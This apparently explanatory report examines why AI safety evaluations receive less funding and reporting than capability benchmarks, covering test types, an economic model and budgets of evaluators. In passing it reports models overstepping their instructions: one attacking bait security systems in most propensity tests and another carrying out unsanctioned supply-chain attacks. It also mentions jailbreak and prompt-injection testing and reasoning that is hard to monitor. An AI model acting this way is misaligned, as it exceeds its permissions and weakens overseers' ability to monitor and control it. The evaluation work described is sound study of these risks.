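# Why AI safety evaluations attract less investment than capability benchmarks

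## What safety evaluations are and what it means to underinvest in them

AI developers test their models before release, and outsiders often test them again afterwards. Some of these tests are capability benchmarks, which use a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule to measure how well a model performs useful work such as coding or mathematics. A safety evaluation is any test meant to show whether a model could cause harm, would tend to cause it, or has safeguards that prevent it.

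Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) was an early complaint that safety evaluations get too little support. Apollo, which tests other companies' models, argued that companies and governments were basing major decisions on a few immature tests, and that nobody had much incentive to build or buy better ones while testing remained mostly voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the economics behind such complaints. Because many harms from AI fall on third parties, companies may have less reason to spend on preventing them than society would like. Whether this holds for tests in particular depends on what counts as a safety evaluation and on what "too little" means.

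### How a test works

A test consists of tasks, a procedure for running a model on them, and a rule that turns the outcome into a score. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a hacking test, uses 41 known bugs in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each bug, the model receives the faulty source code, the fix that programmers later made, and ordinary programming tools. It then has 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one action, to write a program that exploits the bug.

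The score measures how far the model gets through 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary commands on the machine. A grading program checks each step automatically. For example, to test whether the model's program can read memory it should not be able to access, the grader puts a random number there and checks whether the program returns it.

Other tests depend on people. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and search for ways to make the model misbehave. Bengio and colleagues note that red teams, unlike a fixed benchmark, can adapt to the system they are testing, but that researchers have questioned whether the results are reproducible.

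Three different parties may build a test, run it and publish the result. Lee and Brumley, both at Carnegie Mellon University, built ExploitBench, ran nine models on it and put the code online. Anthropic later reported ExploitBench results for its own models in a system card, the document in which a developer reports the tests and risks of a model it releases. Builders may not know whether anyone uses their tests. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One had posted a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but never learned whether any developer used it. The interviewees in industry relied instead on internal red-teaming, user logs and user feedback. Five interviews are too few to show how common this is.

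The main actors are these:

- Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the models, test them internally and decide which results to publish.
- Academics build public benchmarks, and their reward comes mostly as publications, citations and jobs.
- Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are organisations outside the developer that test the developer's models. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, point out that they may face a conflict of interest when the developer pays them.
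- Government institutes test models with public money. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes itself as the largest government team in the field.
- Philanthropic funders, chiefly foundations, pay for tests through grants and expect no income from them.

As Dave and colleagues note, EU law now requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, so testing is less voluntary than it was when Apollo Research wrote.

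### Three kinds of safety evaluation

The tests run on GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, include examples of most kinds. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, measures ordinary capability. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model scored 57.9% on it, compared with 37.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can help cause serious harm, for example in biology or hacking. In October 2026, AISI tested whether coding agents (models that write and run programs on their own) could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools provides less protection than it appears to.

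A propensity evaluation measures how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives users or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that took the hardest tasks from another hacking benchmark and added, as bait, surrounding security systems that the model could attack instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted these systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Later that month, however, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct, because a propensity can appear in one scenario and not in another. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence about situations that the test left out.

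A safeguard test measures whether a model's refusals and filters hold when someone tries to misuse it. In OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests for hacking, which use prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse matter because an attacker can try again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the guardrails of 19 AI systems.

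### When one test belongs to both groups

ExploitBench measures a skill that security firms want to buy and governments fear. When Lee and Brumley published it in May 2026, none of the eight publicly available models reached the top step in the main version of the test. An unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, reached it on 18 of the 41 bugs, and by September Astra had a perfect score.

OpenAI put that score in the opening lines of Astra's launch page, next to results in mathematics and abstract reasoning. Two days earlier, it had cited the same score as part of its evidence that Astra was dangerous enough to meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for managing severe risks, a Critical result requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*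 (2026) reported the slowdown in August, and OpenAI later confirmed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. A score of 100% is an advertisement to customers who want to find flaws in their own software and a warning to officials who worry about attacks on hospitals or power grids.

OpenAI had doubts about the number because the bugs were public and might have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. To address this, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 more recent V8 bugs, on which Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Another remedy is a private test set, whose questions are not published.

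The overlap complicates any comparison between safety and capability testing, because the totals depend on which category includes the hacking tests. It also suggests that incentives may differ within safety testing. A developer has a commercial reason to measure hacking skill whatever it thinks about risk, but no equally direct reason to measure how often its model oversteps its instructions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) observes that safety assessment has historically focused mainly on capabilities, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

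### What underinvestment means

Underinvestment in safety evaluations means spending so little on them that another dollar would bring society more than a dollar's worth of benefit.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set this out formally for benchmarks in general. Let I be investment in a test, B the validity that it buys (how well scores track the thing they are supposed to measure), V(B) the value of that validity to society, and C(I) the cost. Society does best where

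V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I),

which means that the benefit of a little more investment just equals its cost. A private builder captures only a share α of the value. This share is the test's appropriability, a number between 0 and 1, and the builder stops where

α · V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I).

Because each further dollar buys less benefit than the one before, the builder stops too early.

This derivation also applies to capability benchmarks. The builder of a mathematics benchmark, for example, captures less than its full value, so the model predicts underinvestment there too. The claim about safety requires a larger shortfall for safety evaluations, which could come from a smaller α or from higher stakes at the same α. An α below 1 does not prove that a shortfall exists, because governments and foundations can pay for what private builders leave undone.

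There can be fewer safety evaluations than capability benchmarks without underinvestment in either. Suppose that every test costs $1 million, and that the first 60 capability benchmarks and the first 20 safety evaluations each bring society at least $1 million of benefit, while any more would bring less. If builders and funders produce exactly 60 and 20, neither kind is underfunded, even though there are three times as many capability benchmarks.

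Suppose that models become more dangerous, so that the 100th safety evaluation still brings $3 million of benefit, and the benefit of each further evaluation falls steadily to $1 million by the 150th. Builders capture a third of the value and nobody else pays for evaluations. They stop at 100, where their third of the $3 million just covers the $1 million cost. Safety evaluations now outnumber capability benchmarks by 100 to 60, but they are still underfunded, because the next 50 would cost $50 million and bring about $100 million of benefit.

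Raw counts also mislead because tests can overlap or leave gaps. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common testing framework, criticises existing dangerous-capability evaluations as specific to one developer, limited to one capability, or impossible to combine into one profile. Ten such tests may cover less ground than three well-chosen ones.

High cost alone does not mean that society underinvests in safety evaluations. If tests need a secure laboratory or months of expert time, society should buy fewer of them, other things equal. Apollo Research estimated that one good suite of safety evaluations can occupy a small research team for several months, and that running the tests is often only about a tenth of the total cost. Capability benchmarks can be expensive too. Many problems in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, proved unsolvable or badly specified, and producing a corrected version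 required hiring software engineers to check each problem by hand.

Scoring is the easiest difference to mistake for neglect. One builder Li and colleagues interviewed, who worked on mental health, found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm, and needed training sessions and several rounds of labelling. Li and colleagues also cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which disclosed uncertainty about the correct labels. But ExploitBench needs no human judge, so the difficulty depends more on the subject being tested than on whether the evaluation is about safety.

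A further difficulty for safety evaluations of every kind is that low scores are weaker evidence than high ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that success at a task proves a model can do it, while failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Its example is an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in a first test and 71% once other researchers gave it better tools. A misleadingly low score is a missed opportunity for someone selling a model, but on a dangerous task it can falsely reassure a safety evaluator.

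These difficulties mean that each dollar buys less validity, which can make modest spending the right amount. Some of them may also result from modest spending, since better scoring methods cost money to develop.

### The claim in five premises

No one has measured V, the social value of a safety evaluation, so the evidence for underinvestment has to be indirect. The evidence is a visible investment gap and reasons to think that poor incentives cause it, rather than lower need or higher cost. Premises 2 to 5 are separate reasons, and any of them could be wrong without affecting the others.

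1. There is a gap: safety evaluations receive less money, and fewer of them get built and reported, than capability benchmarks. Budgets and counts close to parity would count against this premise. So would a gap that disappears once hacking tests move into the safety column.

2. Builders of safety evaluations capture less of the value they create, because more of it is a spillover, a benefit to people who did not pay. Paying customers for safety evaluations would be evidence against this, as would capability builders who capture just as little. ExploitBench is free to download, even for developers who advertise with it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic model of an AI provider and the firms that use its technology, complicates the premise further. The provider's safety spending does spill over to all the firms, but competition among them also pushes them to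 spend more on safety, while it cuts the profits they would spend from. The model covers safety spending in general, so its bearing on tests is indirect.

3. A high capability score earns a developer more than a good safety result. If customers or investors responded as strongly to safety results, the premise would fail. Astra's launch page is mixed evidence, since OpenAI introduces the model there as the world's "most intelligent and aligned" and puts a propensity result near the top.

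4. Adverse results deter testing, because a developer that looks for danger and finds it may have to delay a product or explain itself in public. Developers that keep testing after expensive results, and publish unflattering ones, weaken this premise. OpenAI delayed Astra and still released it with a list of test results, including, in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the finding that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. One launch is thin evidence, though, and tests that a company chose not to run leave no trace.

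5. Academic credit is weaker for safety evaluations: a researcher who builds one can expect fewer citations, or a poorer chance of publication and employment, than a colleague who builds a capability benchmark. Equal rewards for comparable papers would refute this. The papers do have to be comparable, because a safety benchmark may be newer than the coding benchmark next to it, or measure something on which experts disagree.

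## How many safety tests exist and how many are reported

Premise 1, that there is a gap, could refer to the tests that researchers build, the tests that developers run, or the results that developers publish, and these numbers can differ widely. Outsiders can count released tests and published results, but they rarely see the testing done inside companies, so any estimate of how many tests developers run is a minimum.

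### Tests built

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) counted 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. They began with 44 datasets they already knew, which they listed on a public website. Other researchers suggested 51 more, and the references in the accompanying papers led to another 49. Keyword searches worked badly because they returned thousands of papers and still missed relevant datasets that never mention "safety".

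Most of the datasets are recent. Researchers published nine in or before 2020, 16 in 2021, 17 in 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. Academics and non-profits produced 69 of them without any industry author, while companies produced only 30 on their own.

The count of 144 datasets overstates the number of safety tests in some respects. Only 112 are purely for evaluation, and six consist of model conversations meant for training. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 reuse material from older ones, and ten of those 34 contain nothing new.

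In other respects the count is too low. Röttger and colleagues left out tests of images, audio and code generation, and anything the public cannot download. A biology test that a developer or government keeps private would not appear, and a hacking test like ExploitBench probably wouldn't either. The count mainly covers lists of text prompts, which are among the cheaper tests to build.

The count of 144 also depends on a broad definition of safety. It includes 33 datasets on demographic bias and 23 on whether models share or understand people's ethical and social values. Someone who defines AI safety as preventing serious physical or economic harm might exclude both groups, which would leave 88. The later review that Li and colleagues cite covered 210 safety benchmarks, but it's unclear how much of the increase comes from new tests and how much from different inclusion rules.

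Röttger and colleagues did not count capability benchmarks by the same rules, so their figures cannot show that researchers build fewer safety tests. The figures do make a shortage seem unlikely, at least for chatbots that answer text prompts in English. Safety tests in other languages are clearly scarce, since 113 of the 144 datasets are only in English.

Another way to measure supply is to count research papers. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, tracks six leading AI conferences, which accepted 1,521 papers on "responsible AI" in 2025, up 19% from 1,278 the year before. Security and safety was the largest topic, with 641 papers. The others were fairness and bias (462), transparency and explainability (405), and privacy and data governance (248). A paper could count under more than one topic.

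Responsible-AI papers made up about 8% of accepted papers at four general conferences (AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2025. Stanford HAI describes that share as flat since 2019, although AAAI's share fell in 2025 from about 13% the year before. The number of responsible-AI papers has risen mostly because the conferences have grown.

Stanford HAI found the papers in the 8% by keyword, so a new defence against attacks can count just as much as a new test. The other 92% covers the rest of machine learning, most of which isn't capability benchmarking either, so the 8% shouldn't be read as safety's share of testing.

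Many safety tests also appear outside the six conferences. Of the 144 datasets in *SafetyPrompts*, 68 came out at computational linguistics conferences, which Stanford HAI does not track, and only 33 at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. Röttger and colleagues found 59 new datasets in 2024 across all venues, while the six conferences accepted 521 papers on security and safety that year. Even if all 59 had come from the six conferences, they would account for only about one in nine of those papers.

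### Tests used

By March 2024, researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks, and developers had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) takes these figures from an early version of the *SafetyPrompts* review. The updated review, which covers more datasets and newer models, found that developers had used 14 of 144.

To get that number, Röttger and colleagues took the top 50 entries on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on user votes, on July 25, 2024. The 50 entries were versions of 29 models. For each model, they read the developer's technical report, blog post or model card and noted which safety results it contained. The number therefore covers only tests that developers reported, not any they ran without mentioning.

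Of the 29 releases, 16 came with at least one numerical safety result and 13 came with none. The 13 included the top-ranked model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose launch post described safety measures but gave no figures. Of the 16 with results, 11 relied at least partly on the developer's undisclosed data, and three of those 11 (Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3) relied on it entirely.

Comparing 14 with 144 understates how much developers used the available tests. The list of datasets runs to December 2024 but the list of models stops in July, so some datasets came out too late for developers to have used them. Only 85 of the datasets date from before 2024, and 14 is about a sixth of that. The datasets also overlap so much that developers have no reason to run all of them.

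Eight releases reported results on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and six reported results on BBQ, which tests for social bias. No other open dataset appeared in more than three releases, and six of the 14 datasets appeared in only one, so a buyer could seldom compare two models on the same safety test.

Developers also favoured older tests. The five most popular datasets all date from 2020 to 2022, although more than two thirds of the 144 came out in 2023 or later. Two of the five, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, ask a model to continue a piece of text, which is how people used language models before chatbots. Röttger and colleagues argue that such tests no longer reflect realistic use and that better replacements are available. But they did not judge the quality of individual datasets, so some of the newer ones may go unused because they are poor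 tests.

Benchmark collections were not much more consistent in which safety datasets they included. Röttger and colleagues looked at nine popular collections, three of them devoted to safety, and found 26 open safety datasets across them, 17 of which appeared in just one collection.

Kaiyom and colleagues, a group centred at Stanford, checked which combinations of five safety tests and 24 prominent models already had a public result from either the model's developer or the test's creators. They gave partial credit where someone had tested only an earlier version of the model. They found the coverage poor, so they ran all 120 combinations themselves.

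The tests in *HELM Safety* ranged from 100 short prompts to 58,492 multiple-choice questions, and automated judges scored all but one of the tests. An academic group could therefore produce results that developers had not supplied, so it is hard to blame cost for the developers' omission. This applies only to simple tests. Outsiders would find it much harder to study whether novices can carry out dangerous laboratory work with a model's help.

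A filled cell in a coverage table can also give readers very little information. Kaiyom and colleagues tested models on HarmBench, which measures whether models comply with harmful requests, using both ordinary prompts and prompts with automatically generated text designed to break through refusals. On average, models scored 26% worse on the altered prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 0.633 to 0.281, where 1 is the safest score. A developer that published only the higher score could get the same credit in the table as one that published both.

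### Results published

The most direct comparison between safety and capability reporting is a pair of tables from Stanford HAI. They cover the same seven models, one for nine capability tests and the other for nine responsible-AI tests, and show a tick wherever the developer reported a result. The capability tests include exam questions (MMLU and GPQA), competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and software repair (SWE-bench Verified). The responsible-AI tests include BBQ, two tests of resistance to harmful requests (HarmBench and StrongREJECT) and a hacking test (Cybench).

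| Model | Capability tests reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI tests reported (of 9) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

Developers were about seven times as likely to report a result on a capability test as on a responsible-AI test. The gap does not depend on any single model. Excluding Grok 4.1, which has no reported results in either table, the reporting rates are 67% for capability tests and 9% for responsible-AI tests. Excluding Claude Opus 4.5 instead, which accounts for three of the five responsible-AI results, the rates are 52% and 4%.

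The choice of tests matters more. Stanford HAI describes the capability benchmarks as the industry's shared standard, so they are popular almost by definition. If the responsible-AI list includes tests that developers have stopped using or never adopted, the selection explains some of the gap. BBQ, one of the tests on that list, dates from 2021.

A fairer comparison would use the safety tests that developers report most often. In the 2024 figures from *SafetyPrompts*, the five most popular open safety datasets had 8, 6, 3, 3 and 3 reported results across 29 model releases, which is 23 out of a possible 145, or 16%. The 16% is only roughly comparable with the 57% because those models are older than the ones in the AI Index, but it suggests that choosing more popular safety tests would narrow the gap and still leave a large one.

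Stanford HAI notes that developers run internal evaluations, red-teaming and alignment tests, but rarely publish the results on a common set of benchmarks that outsiders can use to compare models. Empty cells therefore do not necessarily mean that developers ignore safety.

A table like this can miss many published safety results. OpenAI published results for its newer GPT-6 Astra from its own jailbreak and propensity tests, but these would add no ticks because the tests are not among the nine. Readers can use the results to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, but not with a model from Google or Anthropic.

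ExploitBench is different because both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported scores on it. One example can't establish a pattern, but a hacking test is the kind we would expect more than one developer to report if commercial value decides which safety tests become common standards. Outside hacking, the safety results reported for the newest models may narrow the gap in numbers without making developers much easier to compare.

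According to Stanford HAI, independent public evaluators such as Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) also focus overwhelmingly on reasoning, coding, mathematics and work with images rather than safety. This is partly because some safety properties depend on context. A measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may be wrong for a hospital, so a single score for all uses would not mean much.

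That explanation is weaker for refusals and jailbreak resistance, which Stanford HAI considers more uniformly applicable. Yet among the seven models, only GPT-5.2 had a reported result on StrongREJECT. Difficulty of measurement therefore explains some of the empty cells, but probably not all.

### Reporting by Chinese developers

SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm, did a much larger survey of safety reporting in China. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on the findings. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine leading companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It looked for published safety results that it could match to a specific model.

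Of 857 model releases, SemiAnalysis found safety results that its reviewers could tie to the model for 31, or 3.6%. Only nine releases, or 1.1%, had results available at or before launch, when they would be most useful to someone deciding whether to adopt the model. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information, but no result that the reviewers could tie to the model.

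The 3.6% is not comparable with the 55% of releases that had a numerical safety result in *SafetyPrompts*. Röttger and colleagues looked only at models near the top of a leaderboard, whose developers have the most resources and receive the most attention. SemiAnalysis included all 857 releases from nine companies, or about 95 per company. Many of these are probably minor variants, and a company that tested one model in a family thoroughly may not have published separate results for the rest. The SemiAnalysis count also begins in 2021, when few safety tests existed.

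The published figures also do not show how many of the 857 releases came with capability results, or how many releases by American companies would pass the same check. The AI Index offers limited evidence on both points. In it, DeepSeek-V3.2 had results on six capability tests and Gemini 3 had results on eight, but neither had results on any responsible-AI tests, so the pattern isn't unique to China.

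The companies may also have tested their models privately, as China Economic Review notes. Some testing also takes place outside the companies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, describes a 2026 programme with five categories, including tests of coding models, smartphones and agents. A search for results published by developers could easily miss this work.

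A count of the safety results that developers disclose misses tests run by others, including foreign governments. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that the Chinese developer Z.ai had reported no agent-security benchmark results for its model GLM-5.2. CAISI then tested the model itself and published the result. It hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents that the model read while working. For each combination of four malicious tasks and three hiding places, it picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks.

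### What counts as a safety test

All of these ratios depend on which tests count as safety tests, and that label can be misleading. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, compared scores on safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that many of the scores closely track capability. A developer can therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

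This can happen without any intent to deceive. A test of truthfulness, for example, may reward a model for knowing more facts, so a larger model scores higher even if nobody has worked on its honesty. The improvement may still make users safer, since fewer will receive false medical advice. But the developer would have made it anyway to sell a better model, so such a score is poor evidence that the developer is investing in safety for its own sake.

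TruthfulQA was the most popular safety dataset in the 2024 count, but Röttger and colleagues observe that developers often present it as a capability test. Developers reported roughly 36 results on the 14 open safety datasets they used, eight of them on TruthfulQA. Counting it as a capability test would remove more than a fifth of those results.

Dangerous-capability evaluations raise a different problem, because their scores are supposed to track capability. Four of the nine responsible-AI tests in the AI Index are this type. Cybench consists of hacking tasks, and WMDP consists of questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. MakeMePay and MakeMeSay measure how well a model can manipulate another model into giving it money or saying a particular word.

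Stanford HAI counts Cybench, a hacking test, as a responsible-AI test, so the gap in its tables does not come from classifying hacking tests as capability tests. A stricter definition, limited to how models behave and whether their safeguards hold, would exclude all four of these tests and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. That would leave four tests and seven models, or 28 cells, of which at most five (18%) could contain a result, compared with 57% for the capability tests. If all five reported results were on the remaining tests, the ratio between the capability and safety reporting rates would fall from seven to one to about three to one. It would be higher than three to one if any were on the excluded tests.

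## How much money goes to safety evaluation

Spending is a more direct measure of investment than counts of tests or published results, because one test may be a short list of prompts and another may occupy a team for months. Governments and non-profits publish many of their budgets and grants, but developers publish very little about what they spend on either safety or capability tests.

### Budgets and grants

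METR, a non-profit evaluator that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, spent $8.2 million in 2024 and took in $13.6 million, according to *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, ProPublica's summary of its tax filing. About half of the spending went on pay. The full cost of its work may have been a little higher, because related organisations also paid six people in the filing a total of about $458,000.

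In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than eight times what it spent in all of 2024. The main uses listed in METR's *Updates* are studying what agents can do on their own, tracking recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), evaluating monitoring systems, assessing risks and investigating incidents. The commitments may cover several years. If METR spends the $71 million over three years, it will have about $24 million a year, nearly three times its 2024 spending.

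AISI, the British government institute, has far more. DSIT, the UK's science and technology ministry, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, enough to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). The drop to £60 million is a 9% cut before inflation, while DSIT expected its total research budget to grow in real terms.

A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI to test new systems, do research and develop technical standards. This would add £30 million a year to AISI's budget (50% more than planned) if spread over the four years from 2026/27, or £40 million a year (67% more) if spread over the last three of those years.

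CAISI, the US testing centre, is much smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a letter asking for more money, U.S. House members (2026) put CAISI's share of NIST's latest budget at $10 million. That figure was a ceiling, since Congress agreed on "up to" $10 million for CAISI, within "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research, according to wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ. In a June presentation, however, NIST (2026) gave CAISI's starting level as $11.0 million and asked Congress to raise it to $28.0 million for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October.

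Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts AISI's extra £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, the £60 million DSIT originally planned for 2026/27 is about $80 million, seven to eight times CAISI's budget. Even if Congress grants CAISI the full $28 million, AISI will have nearly three times as much, not counting the extra money.

Philanthropic grants are harder to classify. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports work to reduce risks from AI. In October 2026, it gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures and forecasts AI progress. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, totaling $47.8 million.

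These are the yearly budgets:

| Organisation | Year | Amount | Who pays | What it pays for |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| METR | 2024 | $8.2 million spent | Donors | Measuring agents' abilities and the risks they pose |
| AISI | 2025/26 | £66 million | UK government | Testing models and related research |
| AISI | 2026/27 | £60 million planned, before the October increase | UK government | The same work |
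| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | $10–11 million | US government | Testing models, research and standards |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2027 | $28 million requested | US government | More testing, including for hacking and for chemical and biological threats |

The next table lists grants and commitments, which may cover several years and so shouldn't be added to the yearly budgets:

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Who pays | What it pays for |
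|---|---|---:|---|---|
| METR | February–August 2026 | About $71 million | Donors | Capability studies, risk assessments, tests of monitoring, incident investigations |
| AISI | October 2026 | £120 million | UK government | Testing, research and technical standards |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | $22.7 million | Coefficient Giving | General support |
| Epoch AI | March 2026 | $2.7 million | Coefficient Giving | A public tracker of data centres |
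| Epoch AI | April 2025 | $8.5 million | Coefficient Giving | General support |

### Why totals mislead

Adding up everything that governments and donors spend on "AI safety" or "AI security" can overstate how much goes to safety evaluation. In the British announcement, the Treasury included £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the country's infrastructure, and £60 million for AI-based cyber defences, alongside the money for AISI. A newspaper could fairly describe the whole £415 million as spending on AI security.

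Only AISI's £120 million, or 29% of that total, goes to an organisation whose job is to test AI models, and that money also pays for research and standards. The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The laboratory won't test whether a new model can help a novice make a pathogen, though it may still be an excellent use of public money.

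The $22.7 million grant to Epoch AI is hard to classify for a different reason. The funder's motive was safety, but much of the money pays for work that measures capability. Epoch built FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, with OpenAI, and has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. It describes itself as neutral on whether advancing AI is good for the world, and acknowledges that many of its projects may do so. Good forecasts of AI progress can help governments prepare for danger, but a mathematics score isn't a safety evaluation in the sense used here.

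CAISI's budget also combines safety evaluation with other work. NIST's request includes tests for hacking and for chemical and biological threats, as well as analysis of leading Chinese models. The stated purpose of the increase is to speed up American AI innovation and the adoption of American AI abroad. CAISI's funding may therefore pay for dangerous-capability evaluations or for comparisons of American and Chinese models' general ability.

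Adding up budgets can also count the same money twice. METR names AISI among its funders, so any money AISI gives METR appears in both organisations' accounts. Epoch AI lists METR and DSIT among the organisations it has worked with, and its work with METR includes a 2025 project to build a software engineering benchmark.

Other resources never appear in a budget. METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are small pieces of text, and developers charge for the use of a model by the number of tokens, so free tokens amount to free computing power.

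Such gifts can be worth more than the cash. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models, twice the public money the Treasury announced for the laboratory. The face value of credits probably overstates what they cost a developer, since a model's list price normally includes a profit. But an evaluator without credits would have to pay that price, so a funding total that omits them understates the resources behind a test.

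### How far the answer moves with the definition

METR's $71 million and Epoch AI's $22.7 million make a convenient example, because both organisations are non-profits that measure leading models. Under a broad definition, all of METR's work is safety evaluation, including its measurements of what agents can do on their own. If all of Epoch's work counts as capability measurement, the ratio of safety money to capability money is

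71 ÷ 22.7 ≈ 3.1.

A narrow definition would again leave out dangerous-capability evaluations. METR describes its past research as focused on what agents can do, and its work on whether they take unintended actions as more recent. Two of the five uses it names for the new money, autonomous capabilities and recursive self-improvement, are mainly about capability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that METR divides the $71 million equally among the five. Then $28.4 million moves to the capability side and $42.6 million remains on the safety side, so the ratio becomes

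42.6 ÷ (22.7 + 28.4) ≈ 0.8.

Safety has gone from receiving three times as much as capability to receiving less, although neither organisation's funding has changed. If we instead sorted the grants by the funders' motives, Epoch's grant would also count as safety money, leaving no capability money for comparison.

Neither ratio describes the whole field, because both leave out governments, developers and commercial evaluators such as Arena. They do show that a claim such as "safety gets a third as much as capability" means little unless the person making it says how dangerous-capability evaluations were classified. The broad definition fits this subject better, since a test of whether an agent could evade its developer's control is meant to reveal a possible harm. The narrow one is more useful for asking whether anyone pays for tests that have no obvious commercial use.

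The total with which we compare safety spending matters just as much. CAISI's $10 million is 0.5% of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave NIST for fiscal 2026, or 0.8% if we leave out the projects that members of Congress added for particular recipients. It is 18% of the $55 million for NIST's AI research. None of these percentages compares spending on safety evaluations with spending on capability benchmarks.

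Under the administration's 2027 request, CAISI's share of NIST's budget would rise more than fivefold, from 0.6% to 3.3%. This is partly because the request would multiply CAISI's budget by about 2.5, and partly because it would cut NIST's total to $854 million.

Comparisons with what AI companies spend on data centres have a similar weakness. Building a test costs far less than building a data centre, so both safety evaluations and capability benchmarks would look tiny. To find out whether incentives favour capability tests, we would need to compare spending on the two kinds of test.

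### What developers spend

The biggest gap in the figures is AI companies' own spending. To compare what they spend on safety evaluations and capability benchmarks, outsiders would need to know how many employees build and run each kind of test, how much computing power the tests use, and how much the companies pay outside contractors. They would also need to know whether each company counts its hacking tests as safety or capability tests.

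These missing sums could easily exceed the known ones. If a single developer employed 100 people on safety evaluations at $500,000 each per year, including computing power, it would spend $50 million a year, about six times what METR spent in 2024. These figures are hypothetical but plausible for a large AI company. Spending on capability evaluations is also uncertain, since developers test capabilities throughout training to decide which version of a model to keep. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the industry's ratio of safety to capability evaluation spending, or even be sure which is larger.

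Companies other than the leading AI developers also spend money on tests. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that Cisco, the networking company, had built its own benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure them. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial need for hacking tests.

### Time, access and computing power

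Testers say they lack time and access to models as well as money. Some told Axios they now get only days to study a model before its release, when they used to get weeks. Researchers often have to share one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how many requests they can send through it. They soon reach the limit and can't finish a large evaluation in time.

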